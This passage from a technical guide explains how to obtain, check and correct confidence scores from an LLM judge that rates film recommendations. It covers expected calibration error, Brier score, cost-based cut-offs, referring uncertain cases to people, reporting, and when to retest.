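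The best near misses for the film service are films that users rejected even though the genre matched their favourites. If the developer invents near misses instead, some may be films the user would like. For example, someone who gave a director's last three films one star may still be curious about the fourth.

### Three ways to get a probability

A yes alone doesn't show how close the decision was. If the judge also gives a probability that the film is plausible, the developer can move the cut-off without rewriting the prompt.

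Before writing each token, a language model assigns a *token probability* to every possible next token. Dividing the probability of "yes" by the sum for "yes" and "no" gives a score between 0 and 1. If the judge writes its reason first, the score is often close to 0 or 1, because the reason has already determined the answer. Many providers also withhold token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returns them only in some configurations.

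*Stated confidence* is a percentage that the judge writes next to its verdict. It works with any model, but models tend to repeat a few round numbers. The developer must also check what the percentage refers to, since 80% confidence in a no means a 20% probability of yes.

With *repeated runs*, the judge answers the same prompt several times with some randomness switched on, and the share of yes verdicts is the score. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and if the judge misreads the user's history the same way each time, every run will give the same wrong verdict.

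*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be reliable on one such signal and unreliable on another. A developer who tests stated percentages and later switches to token probabilities has to repeat the test.

### Checking the probabilities

A judge is *calibrated* if, of the films it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are plausible. To check this, the developer sorts the labelled pairs into groups by probability and compares each group's average probability with the share that users accepted. A *reliability diagram* plots the share accepted against the average probability, so a calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. The table gives invented results for the 400 development pairs.

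| Average stated probability | Pairs | Plausible, according to users | Share plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96 | 12 | 12.5% |
| 0.30 | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 184 | 168 | 91.3% |

*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (pairs in group / all pairs) × |share plausible − average probability|

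Here it is 0.24 × 0.075 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.46 × 0.037, or 0.075. More than half of it comes from the group at 0.80, where the judge is badly overconfident.

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a plausible film and 0 for an implausible one:

Brier score = sum over pairs of (probability − outcome)² / number of pairs

If every film had exactly its group's average probability, the Brier score would be 0.142, where 0 is perfect. The Brier score is useful alongside ECE because, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, a model can reach an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy. A judge that gave every film in this example a probability of 0.60 could not tell a good film from a bad one, yet its ECE would be 0. Its Brier score would be 0.24.

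### How overconfident judges are

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the three kinds of probability on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is subtly wrong. GPT-4o chose correctly about half the time but usually stated a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its ECE was 0.39 for stated confidence, 0.45 for token probabilities and 0.47 for ten repeated runs, so repeating the runs did not improve calibration.

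A newer model is not always better calibrated. Hsiao had ten models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources and state their confidence. With a standard prompt, the older GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.080, lower than GPT-5.4 (0.127), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.102) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.131). Hsiao also tried a longer prompt that warned the judge it had been overconfident in the past and had it argue for both answers before deciding. The ECE fell to 0.091 for GPT-5.4, 0.081 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.112 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly because of the warning.

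Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on ordinary preferences between two answers. When it was at least 90% confident, it was wrong only 3.5% of the time, but these mistakes made up 41% of its total. The share was 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. People who reviewed only the doubtful cases would therefore miss roughly half of such a judge's errors.

Their most worrying result for recommendation comes from a test in which judges checked general answers for false claims without any source to consult. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.96. A judge of whether a recommendation fits a user's taste also has no source that settles the question. Fabbri and colleagues did not calibrate their podcast judge at Spotify, so their results don't show how well its confidence would have matched listeners' answers.

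The simplest correction is to replace each stated probability with the share measured in its group, so that 0.80 becomes 0.60. *Temperature scaling* instead uses a single number to move all probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it. Li and colleagues fitted that number for JEV on small samples from three tasks. On new cases, it made the probabilities more accurate for one task and less accurate for the other two. The developer should check any correction on the final set.

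### A cut-off from the costs of errors

Suppose the film service uses the judge to remove poor films from lists before users see them. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a film is plausible. Approving it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false yes, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a false no. Approving is cheaper when

p > cost of a false yes / (cost of a false yes + cost of a false no)

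If showing a poor film does three times as much harm as withholding a good one, the cut-off is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. If the two harms are equal, it is 0.50.

The rule works only with calibrated probabilities. If the developer applies the 0.75 cut-off to the judge's stated probabilities in the table, the judge approves both upper groups. It lets through 48 poor films and withholds 24 good ones. Counting each approved poor film three times gives a weighted error total of 48 × 3 + 24, or 168. But only 60% of the films in the 0.80 group are good, which is below the cut-off. Rejecting that group leaves 16 poor films approved and 72 good ones withheld, which lowers the total to 120.

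Like the stricter prompt described earlier, the stricter rule lowers sensitivity, raises specificity and leaves J at 0.60. A developer comparing two recommenders could therefore use either cut-off, provided they apply the same one to both recommenders and measure the judge's error rates at that cut-off.

A calibrated probability also depends on the share of the recommender's films that are plausible. Suppose only 30% of another recommender's films are plausible, and the judge treats plausible and implausible films as before. In the group at 0.95, the share of plausible films falls from 91% to 75%, the cut-off.

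### When the judge should pass

When a user's history doesn't contain enough evidence for either verdict, a judge can pass the case to a person. In an early test of this approach, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) gave GPT-4 a description of a person and asked which of two answers that person would prefer, with a certainty from 1 to 100. On survey questions about public opinion, GPT-4 was right 63.5% of the time overall and 80% of the time when its certainty was at least 80, but only 480 of 3,015 cases reached that level. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate when it was certain than when it was not.

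In a sample of 300 survey questions, GPT-4 matched people's own answers 62% of the time, and the majority vote of three outside raters matched them 63% of the time. Among high-certainty answers, GPT-4 was right in 38 of 48 cases and the raters in 30 of 42, a difference that could be due to chance.

GPT-4 was sometimes highly certain even when it knew little about the person. On a collection of conversations with chatbots, Dong and colleagues cut the description of the person down to its least informative detail. GPT-4 was still highly certain in 92 cases and was right in 88% of them. With the full description, it was highly certain in 120 cases. It had probably recognised answers that most people would prefer. A film judge may also be most certain about films that everyone likes, so the developer should repeat the history swap on the confident verdicts alone.

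Dong and colleagues set their threshold of 80 by hand. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) instead chose thresholds from labelled data to guarantee a minimum level of agreement with people. It starts with a cheap judge and uses a stronger one only when the first judge's confidence is low. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad have a judge with low confidence search the web and try again before it abstains. To set the threshold, they count the errors among accepted verdicts at each possible value, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, and keep the loosest threshold whose limit is acceptable.

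In the film service's table, the judge could decide the films in the lowest and highest groups and leave the 120 in between undecided. It would make 28 errors in 280 verdicts, or 10%, but the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 13.5%. A service that promised at most 10% errors would have to leave more films undecided or collect more labels. The 95% limit holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, so a developer who tries many thresholds needs a stricter limit or a check of the final choice on fresh data.

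Li and colleagues used JEV as the cheap judge and GPT-6 as the strong one. On 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV passed 31% to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder collections, JEV passed on 74% of the pairs, and the combination cost only a quarter less than GPT-6 alone. With about 100 labels, setting the threshold by a cautious lower limit on accuracy instead of the best estimate cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to 5%.

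A stronger model or a web search helps when the judge lacks knowledge about the film, but neither can supply a preference missing from the user's record. In that case it is better to ask the user, because outside raters matched users' own answers on only 62% of films in the study by Lu and colleagues.

If a false yes carries a penalty of 3, a false no 1 and a question to the user 0.3, asking has the lowest expected penalty when the probability that the recommendation fits is between 0.3 and 0.9. Below that range it is better to reject, and above it to approve. Asking about the two middle groups reduces the total penalty from 120 to 96, if users answer reliably.

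The developer should keep the referred films in a recommender's score. Dropping them raises the share of plausible films in the example from 60% to 64%, and it helps recommenders that make many doubtful suggestions the most. If 120 questions are too many, the developer can pick 40 of these films at random, ask only about those, and count each answer three times.

### What to report

A reader should be able to tell what the score means and how far to trust it. The film service's report would include:

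- the claim, the reference label and the answers that count as a yes
- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and the dates of the test
- the number of users and of plausible and implausible pairs for each recommender
- sensitivity and specificity for each recommender, with intervals
- the results of every control test, including failures
- the source of the probabilities, the cut-off and the share of films referred to users
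- the raw share of yes verdicts next to the corrected one.

Fiedler adds that a report should state whether an interval covers uncertainty from the choice of labelled pairs, the choice of pairs to score, repeated runs of the judge, or a combination. When the same users rated both recommenders, the interval calculation should keep each user's answers together.

### When to test again

A new version of the judge needs a new test, which can reuse the old labelled pairs. The prompt may also need revision. Hsiao's longer prompt raised the accuracy of newer models by 0.7 points on average but lowered that of older ones by 1.8. A hosted model can also change without notice. Seven of JEV's 350 decisions on JudgeBench changed between two rounds of Li and colleagues' tests. Running a fixed set of a few hundred pairs every week would reveal a larger shift at little cost.

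New labels are needed when the catalogue or the recommender changes, because the old ones don't measure how accurately the judge assesses the new recommendations. In a changed catalogue, the judge may have little information about films released after its training, and a new supplier's descriptions may be longer or more flattering. A quick check with 100 answers, about 40 of them for implausible films, would usually reveal a fall in specificity from 0.70 to 0.45 but would often miss a fall to 0.60.

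A judge's confidence needs rechecking for each new group of users, even if its accuracy seems stable. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. In English, both were about equally well calibrated. In African languages, the expected calibration error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities. A film service that set its cut-off with English-speaking users would need new labels before using that cut-off for viewers who read descriptions in Swahili or Yoruba.
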